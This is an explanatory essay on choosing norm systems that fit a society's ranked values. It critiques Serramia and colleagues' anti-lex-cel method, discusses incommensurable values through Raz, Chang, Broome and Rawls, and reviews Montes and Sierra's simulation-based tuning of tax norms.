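Serramia and colleagues designed anti-lex-cel to satisfy two axioms. Order dominance requires a single norm to rank above any set of less preferred norms. Size dominance requires that adding a norm never makes a norm system worse, and under anti-lex-cel, adding one always makes the system better.

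Other rankings also satisfy these two axioms. In his thesis, Serramia Amoros therefore gives four axioms that only anti-lex-cel satisfies:

- Simple dominance: if one norm ranks above another, the set containing only the first ranks above the set containing only the second.
- Neutrality: renaming the norms does not change the result.
- Size monotonicity: if one set is at least as good as another, adding norms to it makes it strictly better than the other.
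- Independence of the worst elements: if one set is strictly better than another, it stays better when the other gains norms that rank below everything in the better set.

### The border under each order of values

Listing and sorting all the norm systems would take too long when there are many candidate norms. Serramia and colleagues instead give each norm a coefficient and use an integer program to find the sound norm system whose coefficients have the highest sum. The variables xᵢ and the ten soundness constraints are the same as in the weighted method, and only the objective depends on the order of the values.

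| Order of values | Objective to maximise | Total for {n1} | Highest total for a controlled border |
|---|---|---|---|
| free movement first | 7x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇ | 7 | 3 |
| safety first | x₁ + 2x₂ + … + 2x₇ | 1 | 6 |
| tied | x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇ | 1 | 3 |

The open border wins when free movement ranks first, and a controlled border with three safety norms wins when safety ranks first. Serramia and colleagues list two winners when safety ranks first, {n2, n4, n5} and {n3, n4, n5}, but all six complete controlled systems tie, as they do under the weighted method.

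A solver normally returns only one of the six solutions. To find the others, the regulator can add a constraint that excludes the solution just found, such as x₂ + x₄ + x₅ ≤ 2, and solve again, repeating this until the total falls.

The same six systems win when the two values are tied, but only because the list contains more compatible safety norms than free-movement norms. Serramia and colleagues criticise the weighted method for favouring values that many norms support, but their own method does the same when values are tied.

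The 2020 definition also fails when the same norms promote two values of different rank. Suppose the country adds short queues as a third and lowest value, and only free crossing promotes it. The group {n1} should then rank above the safety group because of free movement, and below it because of short queues. Both requirements can be met only if the groups tie. All seven norms then tie and a controlled border wins, so free crossing loses because it promotes an additional value.

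Serramia Amoros's version avoids this problem by skipping the groups and counting how many values a norm promotes at each rank. Free crossing has the counts 1, 0, 1 and each safety norm has 0, 1, 0, so free crossing still ranks first.

### Why the coefficients work, and how large they become

The coefficients make every norm worth more than all the norms in lower classes combined. If class j contains mⱼ norms, the coefficient of each norm in class k is

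c_k = 1 + Σ mⱼcⱼ, summing over all classes j below k

Norms in the lowest class have a coefficient of 1. In the border example, when free movement is ranked first, the six safety norms can total at most 6, so free crossing gets a coefficient of 7.

To see why this reproduces the ranking, suppose norm systems A and B contain equally many norms from every class above class k, but A contains more from class k. Class k then adds at least c_k more to A's total than to B's. The lower classes can add at most Σ mⱼcⱼ = c_k − 1 more to B's total than to A's, which happens when B contains all of their norms and A contains none. A's total is therefore higher by at least 1. Two systems have equal totals only if they contain equally many norms from every class.

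So the method does use numbers, although the regulator does not have to supply them. The numbers depend on the list of candidate norms, not on how much anyone cares about a value. If the country added another safety norm to the list, the coefficient of free crossing would rise from 7 to 8.

The coefficients grow quickly. If there are r classes of m norms each, every coefficient is m + 1 times the one below it:

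c_k = c_{k+1} + m·c_{k+1} = (m + 1)·c_{k+1}

The top coefficient is therefore (m + 1)^(r−1). For ten classes of ten norms, that is 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion.

Numbers this large cause trouble in practice because solvers such as CPLEX stop by default once they can prove that a solution is within 0.01% of the best one. Any norm system with a norm from the top class has a total of at least about 2.4 billion, and 0.01% of that is about 236,000. A norm in the sixth class from the bottom has a coefficient of only 161,051, so the solver could stop with a mistake in any of the bottom six classes.

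A stricter stopping rule helps only up to a point, because the coefficients can become too large for standard floating-point arithmetic to represent exactly. It can represent every whole number only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. With nineteen classes, one for each of Schwartz's values, and ten norms per class, the top coefficient would be about 5.6 × 10¹⁸. There can also be far more classes than values, up to 1,023 for ten strictly ranked values, because norms that promote different combinations of values usually fall into different classes.

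The remedy is to optimise one class at a time. The regulator first finds the largest number of top-class norms that a sound system can contain, and adds a constraint that fixes this number. The next run maximises the number of norms from the class below, and so on. In the border example, with free movement ranked first, the first run maximises x₁ and gets 1. With x₁ fixed at 1, the second run cannot add any safety norm. Each run uses only coefficients of 0 and 1, so the size of the numbers no longer matters. However, the method needs one run per class, and each run can still be slow if the norms have many conflicts.

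### Choosing students and city projects the same way

The method can select things other than norms. Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues (2021), in *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment*, describe a head teacher who must decide which students to admit. The school's policy ranks features of students, such as coming from a poor neighbourhood, but not the students themselves. Constraints such as the budget also rule out some sets of students.

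The general problem, called dominant set selection, starts with a set of elements, a ranking of their features, a record of which features each element has, and a test of whether a set is feasible. The goal is to find a feasible set that no other feasible set dominates. To compare two sets, the method lines up the elements of each from best to worst. The set with the better element at the first difference dominates. If one set runs out before any difference appears, the larger set dominates. When the elements are norms, the features are values and the feasible sets are the sound norm systems.

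A regulator cannot confirm a solution by trying single changes. Serramia and colleagues informally describe the solution as a feasible set that becomes infeasible if one adds an element or exchanges one for a better element, but this description is too loose. In the border example, with free movement ranked first, {n2, n4, n5} fits the description because adding free crossing (n1), or exchanging any one of the three norms for it, creates a conflict. Yet {n2, n4, n5} is not the solution, since {n1} dominates it.

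In *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023) apply the approach to ten projects from Barcelona's participatory budget. They suppose that the city has €2.5 million and that residents rank green spaces first, followed by traffic calming, culture, mobility, monuments and sport. If the city funded projects in order of votes until it couldn't afford the next one, it would fund only two, a park and a sports ground. Using the ranking of values, it would fund eight projects for €2.215 million, including all four that create or improve green spaces.

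However, the ranking of values makes no difference here. The eight projects have 18,109 votes in total, more than any other affordable set, so a city that ignored values and maximised total votes would fund the same eight.

Ranking the elements first and the sets afterwards can even work against the top value. Suppose a city's highest priority is green spaces, and its budget covers either one project that creates a green space and restores a monument, or three projects that each create a green space. The combined project ranks above each of the others because it also restores a monument. It is therefore in a higher class, so anti-lex-cel ranks it above all three together, and the city gets one green space instead of three. Comparing how many times each set serves each value, from the top value down, would select the three green spaces.

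### Norms that harm values

The 2020 method records only which values a norm promotes. Serramia and colleagues' 2023 paper gives an example where this leads to a bad choice. A hospital has four candidate norms and ranks the right to medical care above austerity.

| Norm | Effect on the right to care | Effect on austerity |
|---|---|---|
| admit everyone | high promotion | high demotion |
| admit the young | promotion | demotion |
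| refuse the elderly | high demotion | high promotion |
| refuse everyone | high demotion | high promotion |

The 2020 method treats admitting everyone and admitting the young as equally good, since both promote the right to care. Admitting everyone conflicts with refusing the elderly, but admitting the young does not. By size dominance, the method therefore combines admitting the young with refusing the elderly, which also promotes austerity, so the hospital admits the young and turns the elderly away.

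The extended method uses labels like those in the table. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues argue that decision makers can supply labels more easily than numerical degrees. For each rank of values, the method counts the values that a norm promotes with the strongest label and subtracts the number it demotes with that label. It does the same for each weaker label, then moves to the next rank. It then ranks the norms by comparing these numbers in order.

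Admitting everyone starts with 1 because it highly promotes the right to care. Admitting the young starts with 0, followed by 1 for the weaker label. Both refusals start with −1. The method discards any norm that does not rank above an imaginary neutral norm with 0 everywhere, which removes both refusals. Admitting everyone ranks above admitting the young, and a sound system cannot contain both, so anti-lex-cel selects admitting everyone.

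Serramia and colleagues also test the weighted method on this case, with the right to care counting twice as much as austerity. The method selects only the admission of the young, which scores 0.6, while admitting everyone scores 0.5. With the same promotion degrees, admitting everyone would score higher if the right to care counted more than 2.67 times as much as austerity. A hospital that values human life far more than saving money would presumably choose a ratio higher than two.

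The extended method has the opposite weakness, because it discards every norm that demotes the top value even slightly without also promoting it. If a passport check slightly demotes free movement, a country that ranks free movement first can never adopt it, no matter how much safety it brings, even if free crossing is not a candidate and nothing conflicts with the check. The 2020 method, which ignores demotion, would in that case adopt as many safety checks as soundness allows.

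The extended method also ignores how harms add up. A norm that slightly promotes the top value passes the test even if it strongly demotes every other value. If ten such norms are compatible, the method selects all ten for the regulator.

### When more norms are not better

Under size dominance, every candidate norm is worth having. A country that ranks safety first therefore gets a document check, a security check and a customs form, even if two of them would make the border safe enough. This conflicts with the minimality that Fitoussi and Tennenholtz wanted, because the method never counts a restriction as a drawback. A regulator who wants fewer norms has to add a constraint, such as a budget or a maximum number of norms.

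Counting norms can also favour narrow rules over a general one. Suppose three narrow norms require a customs form from locals, citizens of neighbouring countries and other foreigners respectively, and a general norm requires it from everyone. A sound system can contain two of the narrow norms, but not all three, and none together with the general norm. Two narrow norms count for more than one general norm in the same class, so with safety first, the method exempts one group of travellers, although requiring the form from everyone would promote safety more. The regulator can correct this by counting the general norm as three, as in the representation criterion of the 2018 weighted method.

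The requirement that exclusive norms never promote the same value is easier to work around. If two incompatible screening procedures both promote safety, the regulator can declare them substitutable instead of exclusive, which gives the same constraint. The proof that the coefficients reproduce the ranking does not use this requirement, and Serramia Amoros leaves it out of his version.

Without it, however, one norm that promotes free movement and a minor value can be chosen even when it excludes three norms that promote only free movement. This is the same problem as with the green spaces.

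### When the order of values changes

A small change in the ranking of values can replace the whole norm system. Serramia Amoros gives an example with four norms at a border. Norm a permits everyone to cross, b prohibits scanning baggage, c obliges travellers to show a passport, and d obliges them to have their baggage scanned. Norms a and b promote free movement, and c and d promote safety. Norm a excludes c, and b excludes d.

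| Order of values | Objective to maximise | Best norm systems |
|---|---|---|
| free movement first | 3x_a + 3x_b + x_c + x_d | {a, b} |
| safety first | x_a + x_b + 3x_c + 3x_d | {c, d} |
| tied | x_a + x_b + x_c + x_d | {a, b}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {c, d} |

If the two values swap ranks, no norm stays in force. This can happen without a large change in opinion. In the European survey data with population weights, for example, raising p from 2 to 3 put religiosity ahead of permissiveness.

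In this example, the weighted method would also switch from {a, b} to {c, d} when safety overtakes free movement, but its scores would show the regulator that the decision is close. With a weight of 1.01 for free movement and 1 for safety, {a, b} would score 2.02 and {c, d} would score 2. A strict ranking gives the same result whether free movement is slightly or much more important than safety. At the seven-norm border, the weighted method is also less sensitive than a strict ranking to small changes when the two values are almost equally important, because it switches to the open border only when free movement counts more than three times as much as safety.

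A regulator can test for this by solving the problem once for every order that the data plausibly support. Norms that appear in all the solutions are safe to adopt. If none do, as in the example with four norms, treating the two values as tied at least reveals compromises that neither strict order would select. One is {a, d}, which lets everyone cross without a passport but requires a baggage scan. The method gives no reason to prefer one of the four tied systems, so the regulator could ask residents to compare them directly.

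## Ranking, weights or a partial order when values are incommensurable

A regulator who compares norm systems using weighted scores or a strict ranking of values assumes that, for any two systems, either one is better or they are equally good. Some philosophers doubt this when the systems serve very different values. If they are right, the regulator may need an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked.

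### Three borders

Suppose a country has narrowed its choice to three sound norm systems and has tried each of them at one crossing.

| Norm system | Free movement: travellers who cross unstopped | Safety: smuggled weapons that officials find |
|---|---|---|
| open border | 90% | 20% |
| spot checks | 60% | 40% |
| routine checks | 30% | 80% |

Free movement and safety are incommensurable here if no common unit measures both. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) distinguishes the weak claim that no single unit measures every value from the strong claim that no two values share a unit.

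Even if the strong claim is true, people can often tell that one option is better without being able to say by how much.

### The small-improvement argument

Some options do seem to resist ranking. Suppose the regulator judges that neither the open border nor routine checks is better. To find out whether they are equally good, the regulator imagines improved routine checks that stop just as many travellers but find 81% of the weapons. The argument then has four steps:

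1. Neither the open border nor routine checks is better than the other.
2. The improved checks are better than routine checks.
3. The improved checks are not better than the open border.
4. If the open border and routine checks were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. By steps 2 and 3, they are not equally good.

Step 3 is plausible because one percentage point seems too little to settle a choice between such different borders. Andersson and Herlitz trace this test to the philosopher Joseph Raz in *Value Incommensurability*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz's example compares successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where making the legal career slightly better does not make it better than the musical one.

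One objection is that the first step rests on ignorance, since one border may be better even if nobody can tell which. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) answers with a choice between coffee and tea. A person can judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still would not taste better than the coffee. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation here because she is the authority on her own taste, though no regulator has such authority over borders.

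Chang therefore adds a version that does not depend on judging any particular pair. Suppose a large enough raise would make one career better than a second, very different one, and a large enough cut would make it worse. If a single dollar can never turn the worse career into the better one, then at some salary in between, neither is better. They cannot be equally good at that salary either, because then 50 cents less would make the first career worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn the worse career into the better one.

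### Incomparable, on a par, or vague

Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. Chang argues that they can compare in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Suppose also that a series of sculptors runs from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly less creative than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. If one small difference cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

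Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this reasoning relies on the vagueness of the word "comparable". Similar reasoning in small steps would prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald.

John Broome, in his chapter of the book edited by Andersson and Herlitz, argues that incommensurability is entirely a matter of vagueness. He discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between staying in occupied France with his mother and trying to join the Free French forces in Britain. Leaving was definitely better if the journey was almost sure to succeed, and staying was definitely better if it was almost sure to fail. For some chances of success in between, there is no definite answer to which was better, just as there is no definite answer to whether some colours between red and orange are red. A vague word has several acceptable precise meanings, or sharpenings, and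 a statement is definitely true only if it is true under all of them. Broome therefore holds that in these in-between cases it is indeterminate whether leaving is better, whereas Raz and Chang hold that it is false that leaving is better.

Broome's original argument relied on a "collapsing principle". It says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y fails to be better than X, then Y is definitely better. Broome now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who prefers large countries for holidays but otherwise does not care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely the better destination, but that would be true only if France were definitely large. Broome still regards the principle as some evidence for his view because it is intuitive and may hold in ordinary cases.

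The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If the regulator doesn't know which border is better, further trials at the border may show which one is. If "better" is vague, several exchange rates between the values are acceptable and the regulator should try them all. If the borders are on a par or incomparable, no exchange rate is correct, and more data will not reveal one.

### One exchange rate

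Suppose one point of free movement counts r times as much as one point of safety. The weighted totals are:

| Norm system | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| open border | 65 | 110 | 200 |
| spot checks | 70 | 100 | 160 |
| routine checks | 95 | 110 | 140 |

Routine checks score higher if r is below 1, and the open border scores higher if r is above 1. At r = 1 they tie, but the improved routine checks would beat the open border by 111 to 110. A weighted sum therefore cannot represent the regulator's judgement in the small-improvement argument, because even the slightest improvement breaks a tie.

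Spot checks are never the best option under a constant exchange rate between free movement and safety. Moving from the open border to spot checks loses 30 points of free movement and gains 20 points of safety. Moving from spot checks to routine checks loses another 30 points of free movement but gains 40 points of safety, so anyone who accepts the first exchange should also accept the second.

The rate may not be constant, however. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) represents trade-offs between total satisfaction and equality by curves that connect equally just arrangements. As equality falls along such a curve, it takes more satisfaction to make up for each further loss of equality. Similarly, a country might readily give up some free movement when 90% of travellers cross unstopped, but only reluctantly when 30% do. A rate that varied in this way could favour spot checks, but it would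 still rank every pair.

### Strict priority

A lexicographic ranking needs no exchange rate between values. If free movement comes first, the order is open border, spot checks, routine checks, and if safety comes first, the order is reversed. But the ranking doesn't express incomparability, because it orders every pair of borders that differ at all. It also imposes an extreme trade-off, since when free movement comes first, no gain in safety can make up for any loss of free movement.

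Chang makes a similar point about people who would never sell a friendship. These people plainly put friendship above money, and Chang calls such cases "emphatic comparability". Some philosophers, including Raz, take the refusal as a sign that friendship and money are incomparable, but incomparability is symmetrical, so it can't explain why these people rank friendship higher.

Chang also doubts that values have a fixed order in the abstract. An emergency doctor who could save more lives by working 20 hours a day does nothing wrong by working 16 and sometimes enjoying a good meal, even though human life seems to rank above that pleasure. If Chang is right, a society's general ranking of free movement above safety does not settle every particular conflict between them.

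The best-known defence of strict priority comes from Rawls, who calls it lexical order. His theory of justice gives equal basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and of conscience, priority over economic and social gains. If people balance principles by intuition, he argues, they will balance them differently and have no way to settle the disagreement by argument, whereas a lexical order removes the need to balance them.

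This is a reason to want some priority rule, but not yet a reason to put liberty first. Taylor (2014), in *The Priority of Liberty*, examines three arguments that Rawls gives for that:

- Equal liberties make people equal citizens, which supports their self-respect. Taylor replies that this makes liberty very important without giving it absolute priority. A minor restriction that applied to everyone, such as a ban on Holocaust denial, would hardly damage anyone's self-respect.
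- People may be unable to obey laws that violate their deepest commitments, so they should not agree to principles that allow such laws. Taylor finds this convincing for religious freedom and bodily integrity but weaker for free speech.
- Free people care above all about being able to choose and revise their own aims, and the basic liberties protect this ability. Taylor considers this the most promising argument, though incomplete as Rawls presents it.

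Under the third argument, a value deserves absolute priority only if the interest behind it does. At a border, freedom from arbitrary arrest might meet this standard, but avoiding a short delay would not.

The usual objection to lexical priority is that a trivial gain in the first value outweighs any loss in the second. If free movement comes first, a border where 90.1% of travellers cross unstopped and officials find no weapons ranks above the open border, where 90% cross unstopped and officials find 20% of weapons. Cooter (1989), in *Rawls's Lexical Orderings are Good Economics*, notes that studies of consumer demand do not find preferences of this kind. Brian Barry, one of the critics Taylor cites, considers the priority of liberty "outlandishly extreme".

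Rawls writes that a lexical order seems immoderate and cannot, in general, be strictly correct. He regards it as an approximation that may work under special conditions. One is that the higher principles make definite demands that a society can fully meet, since otherwise the lower principles never matter. Equal liberties may meet this condition, but safety does not, because officials can nearly always make a border a little safer.

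The strict method of Serramia and colleagues avoids this problem only because its list of norms is finite. Once a norm system contains as many top-ranked norms as soundness allows, lower-ranked norms can determine which system is chosen. Whether this happens depends on the list of norms, not on whether the border is already safe enough.

### Debreu's result

Rawls notes that no continuous function can represent a strict priority, or lexical, order in general. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no real-valued function, continuous or not, can represent such an order over two quantities that can each take any real value.

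To see why, suppose that x has priority over y and that some function u gives every better option a higher number. For each x, the option (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so there is an interval between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). Any higher value of x gives an interval that lies entirely above this one, so the intervals never overlap. Each interval therefore contains a different fraction, which would require at least as many fractions as real numbers. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so u cannot exist.

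This result does not apply to norm selection, because a finite list of norms yields only finitely many norm systems. A program can number them from worst to best, and the coefficients of the strict method reproduce this order. For continuous measures such as the percentages at the three borders, numbers can represent the order of any three options, but no single formula can represent the order of all possible borders.

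### Priority up to a threshold

A regulator can give a value priority only up to a sufficient level. Suppose free movement comes first until 60% of travellers cross unstopped, then safety comes first, and any further free movement only breaks ties. The open border and spot checks both reach 60%, and spot checks find more weapons, so spot checks rank first. Routine checks rank last because they don't reach 60%.

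The philosopher James Griffin uses the term "discontinuity" for a related idea, that enough of one value outranks any amount of another. In Chang's illustration, no amount of chocolate could outrank having at least some minimum use of one's limbs, but a very large amount might outrank having less than that minimum. A threshold can also suspend a value's priority when enough is at stake. For example, many people think the duty not to lie outweighs ordinary benefits but would accept a lie that prevented a nuclear war.

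A threshold for free movement turns an open-ended value into a definite demand, as Rawls's condition requires. It also makes the question easier for residents, who can discuss how much free movement is enough without stating an exchange rate.

The disadvantage is that the choice can change suddenly at the threshold. If the regulator raised the threshold from 60% to 61%, spot checks would no longer meet it and the open border would win. The rule also still ranks every pair of borders that differ, so it represents incomparability no better than strict priority does.

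The regulator can also set a minimum for each value, for example 50% for free movement and 30% for safety. Only spot checks meet both. Setting minimums resembles satisficing, the view that a person can be justified in choosing an option that is good enough. If several norm systems meet the minimums, the regulator needs another way to choose between them.

### Partial orders and sets of weights

A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The simplest one uses dominance, where one norm system is better than another if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. None of the three borders dominates another, so the order leaves them unranked. The improved routine checks dominate the original ones but not the open border, as the small-improvement argument requires.

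Dominance often leaves too many options unranked. It cannot rank a border with 91% free movement and 20% safety against one with 90% free movement and 80% safety, although almost everybody would prefer the second. The problem grows with the number of values. If each value were independently equally likely to favour either of two norm systems, one system would dominate the other in half of all pairs when there are two values, but in only one pair in 512 when there are ten.

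The regulator can rank more pairs by using a set of admissible weights. It accepts a range of exchange rates r and treats one norm system as better only if it scores higher at every rate in the range. With r between ½ and 2, the border with 90% and 80% beats the one with 91% and 20% at every rate. The three original borders remain unranked against each other.

The regulator must compare scores calculated at the same rate, rather than ranges of scores. Routine checks score between 95 and 140, and the improved checks between 96 and 141. These ranges overlap almost completely, yet the improved checks score one point higher at every rate. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that representing values by intervals is incompatible with options being on a par.

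Sets of weights fit Broome's view well, because each rate can be treated as one sharpening of "better". His view is also relevant to whether spot checks are an acceptable choice. Andersson and Herlitz describe two rules for choosing when no option is at least as good as all the others. Amartya Sen's rule accepts any option that is not worse than another. It accepts spot checks, because they beat the open border when r is below ⅔ and beat routine checks when r is above 4/3. The other rule accepts an option only if it is best under at least one sharpening, which rules out spot checks because at every rate at least one rival beats them.

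Rejecting spot checks makes sense if the only uncertainty is which exchange rate between the values to use, because spot checks lose at every rate. But if no such rate exists, that result is no reason to exclude a compromise that many residents might prefer.

The range of weights can come from residents' own value systems, or from consensus value systems computed with different settings of p. But such a range measures disagreement between residents, not incommensurability. Each resident may have a precise exchange rate that differs from everyone else's, and residents who all agree may still be unable to compare two borders.

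### What random weights cost

The 2018 weighted method of Serramia and colleagues fills the gaps in a partial order of values with random weights.

Suppose the regulator at the seven-norm border leaves free movement and safety unranked. Their weights, ε₁ and ε₂, are then random numbers between 0 and 1, which we can assume to be uniformly distributed. If we ignore demotion, free crossing scores ε₁ and the three safety norms together score 3ε₂. The open border wins only if ε₁ is more than three times ε₂, which happens one time in six even though the regulator has expressed no preference.

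The odds can also change when the regulator adds a value that no candidate norm affects. If it adds short queues, ranked below free movement but unranked against safety, the weight of free movement becomes ε₁ + ε₃ and the open border wins one time in three. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that the best solutions are not equally probable.

When the weights are random, the regulator cannot give residents a reason for the result. Chance can be an acceptable way to choose between options that nobody can rank. In a public draw between the open border and routine checks, residents would know the odds and see that their values had not decided the outcome. With random weights, they see only the winning norm system. The regulator can avoid this by solving the problem for every order of the unranked values and publishing all the winners.

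### Letting people choose from what remains

A computer can also report the undominated norm systems and leave the final choice to residents or their representatives. For the seven-norm border, if each value's score is the number of norms that promote it, only seven of the 25 sound systems are undominated: free crossing alone and the six complete controlled borders. When norms contain adjustable numbers, such as a tax rate, evolutionary search can look for undominated settings.

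Philosophers disagree about whether such a choice can be justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz holds that each of the remaining options has reasons in its favor, so choosing any of them is reasonable. Chang thinks a choice can be justified between options on a par but not between incomparable ones.

Repeated choices can also leave a country worse off. Suppose it moves from the open border to routine checks that have become slightly less effective, with 30% free movement and 75% safety. Later it moves to a badly run open border, with 85% free movement and 18% safety. Neither option dominates the other at either step, but the country ends up with less free movement and less safety than it started with.

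Broome argues that choosing one option over another also means choosing it over worse versions of the other, unless the chooser repudiates the earlier decision. Chang suggests that committing to an option creates new reasons to keep it. A regulator could apply either idea by recording the options considered each time and ruling out any later system that a recorded option dominates.

### What speaks for each structure

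| Structure | Borders that remain |
|---|---|
| weights with r above 1 | open border |
| weights with r below 1 | routine checks |
| free movement strictly first | open border |
| safety strictly first | routine checks |
| free movement first up to 60% | spot checks |
| minimums of 50% and 30% | spot checks |
| dominance | all three |
| r from ½ to 2, not worse than any other | all three |
| r from ½ to 2, best at some rate | open border and routine checks |

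Weights suit values that people already trade against each other, such as waiting time and cost, provided the regulator has asked people about the exchange rate rather than deriving it from a ranking. They are also practical when officials must decide many similar cases consistently.

Strict priority suits a short list of protections that a society can fully provide and does not want officials to trade away. It is hard to defend for values that norms can always promote a little further. A threshold is usually better for those values, especially if there is a natural minimum, such as the level of safety an international standard requires.

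If the regulator can narrow the exchange rate between values to a range, it can use a set of weights to rule out clearly inferior norm systems without choosing an exact rate it can't justify. Dominance needs less information, because the regulator only has to know which norm system does better on each value. It is the safest starting point when people reject any exchange rate, but it works best with few values and few enough options for residents to compare.

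## Setting the details of norms by simulation

The methods so far choose norms from a fixed list of candidates. Often a regulator already knows what kind of norm it wants and only has to set the numbers, such as a tax rate, a fine or the chance of an inspection. Researchers tune these numbers by running a model society under many settings and measuring how well each one serves a value. They can therefore calculate how far a norm promotes a value from the model's outcomes, instead of needing somebody to state it as in the weighted method.

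### Scoring a norm by the changes it brings

Most of this work builds on a measure from Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to the next. A norm changes where the actions lead. Under a 20% income tax, for example, a worker who receives a salary ends up with only 80% of it. For each value, a preference Prf(s, s′) between −1 and 1 expresses how much better state s′ is than state s. The norm's alignment with the value is the average preference over all the transitions on all the paths that the norm allows:

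Algn = ( Σ over paths Σ over transitions Prf(s, s′) ) / (total number of transitions)

There are usually too many paths to check them all, so a program samples x random paths of l transitions each and divides the sum by x · l.

Suppose two workers own 10 and 20 coins and earn 10 and 20 coins a month. In one of their formulas for equality, Sierra and colleagues measure inequality as the gap between two fortunes divided by the larger one. The preference for a transition is how much inequality falls. The table compares a world without a norm to one where the workers must pool their earnings and split them equally. Inequality is in brackets.

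| | Start | After month 1 | After month 2 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no norm | 10, 20 (0.50) | 20, 40 (0.50) | 30, 60 (0.50) | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 |
| pooling | 10, 20 (0.50) | 25, 35 (0.29) | 40, 50 (0.20) | (0.21 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.15 |

This formula measures improvement, so a society that is equal from the start and stays equal also scores 0. In the self-driving car example in *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023), the norm "always drive slowly" keeps the car safe and scores 0 for safety, while "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. A norm under which a wrecked car stayed wrecked would also score 0. The score also depends on the length of the simulation. A third month of pooling would reduce inequality further, to 0.15, but alignment would drop to 0.12 because the average would then cover three months.

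*Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) avoids the first problem by scoring only the state that each transition reaches. Under its formula for equality, the world without a norm scores 0.33, pooling scores 0.72, and lasting equality would score 1.

The definition of a value can change which norm ranks first. Sierra and colleagues simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They compared no tax, a flat tax and a progressive tax on the winnings, using four definitions of "equality". When one player always made the same move, the progressive tax ranked first under the strictest definition. Under the loosest, which counts only a player's own gain, having no tax ranked first or tied for first. When both players moved at random, none of the three options stood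 out under any definition.

### A tax society of 200 agents

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, turned the measure into a search for the best numbers, and extended the analysis in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022). Their model society has 200 agents, each with a random starting wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of them always try to evade taxes. In every round, the program sorts the agents into five equal groups by wealth, collects taxes, invests the money at a fixed return of 5% and pays it all back. Four norms regulate this:

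- n1 sets a tax rate for each wealth group;
- n2 sets the share of the fund that each group gets back;
- n3 sets the chance of catching an evader, up to 50%;
- n4 sets the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

The two values are equality and fairness. Equality is 1 − 2 · GI, where GI is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Fairness is 2 · P − 1, where P is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group. Montes and Sierra score only the final state, after ten rounds, and average the scores over 500 runs.

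They search with a genetic algorithm that starts with 100 random norm systems. To choose each parent, it draws two systems at random and keeps the one with the higher alignment. It then mixes the numbers of two parents to produce new systems, and carries the five best systems over to the next generation. They run the search for each value alone, for the product of the two alignments, and for a compromise that maximizes the lower of the two.

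| | Tuned for equality | Tuned for fairness | Tuned for the product | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of the fund (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
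| Alignment with equality | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Alignment with fairness | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The search stops once a system scores above 0.9, so the first two systems may not be the best possible, although Montes and Sierra call them all optimal. The exact rates probably don't matter much, because a flat tax of 25% with equal shares reaches an alignment of 0.97 after ten rounds if we ignore the evaders. It multiplies the Gini index by 0.75 / 1.0125 = 0.74 in each round, which lowers the index from 0.33 to 0.017.

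The norms tuned for equality raise the fairness score from −0.59 in the starting society to −0.28, although Montes and Sierra conclude that these norms badly neglect fairness. The score rises because the share of evaders who are in the poorest group grows from about a fifth to 36%. It remains negative only because the formula puts zero at 50%.

A better reason for concern is that some evaders become the richest members of the society under these norms. The Gini index does not reflect this, because it ignores who owns what. It also ignores total wealth, so a society where everybody has a single coin would score a perfect 1. The fairness indicator has a similar limitation. The norms tuned for fairness push nearly all the evaders into the poorest group, but partly by taxing the upper groups heavily and sending the money to the middle, which makes many honest taxpayers poorer too.

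### How much each norm contributes

To find out which norms do the work, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. The program switches the norms on one after another and records how much the alignment changes when each norm joins. A norm's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ ( |K|! (|N| − |K| − 1)! / |N|! ) · ( Algn(K ∪ {nᵢ}) − Algn(K) )

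The sum covers every subset K of the norm system N that does not contain nᵢ. When a norm is off, its parameters are set to baseline values, which are no taxes, equal shares for all groups, no detection and no fines.

| Norm | Tuned for equality | Tuned for fairness | Tuned for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1: tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| n2: redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| n3: detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
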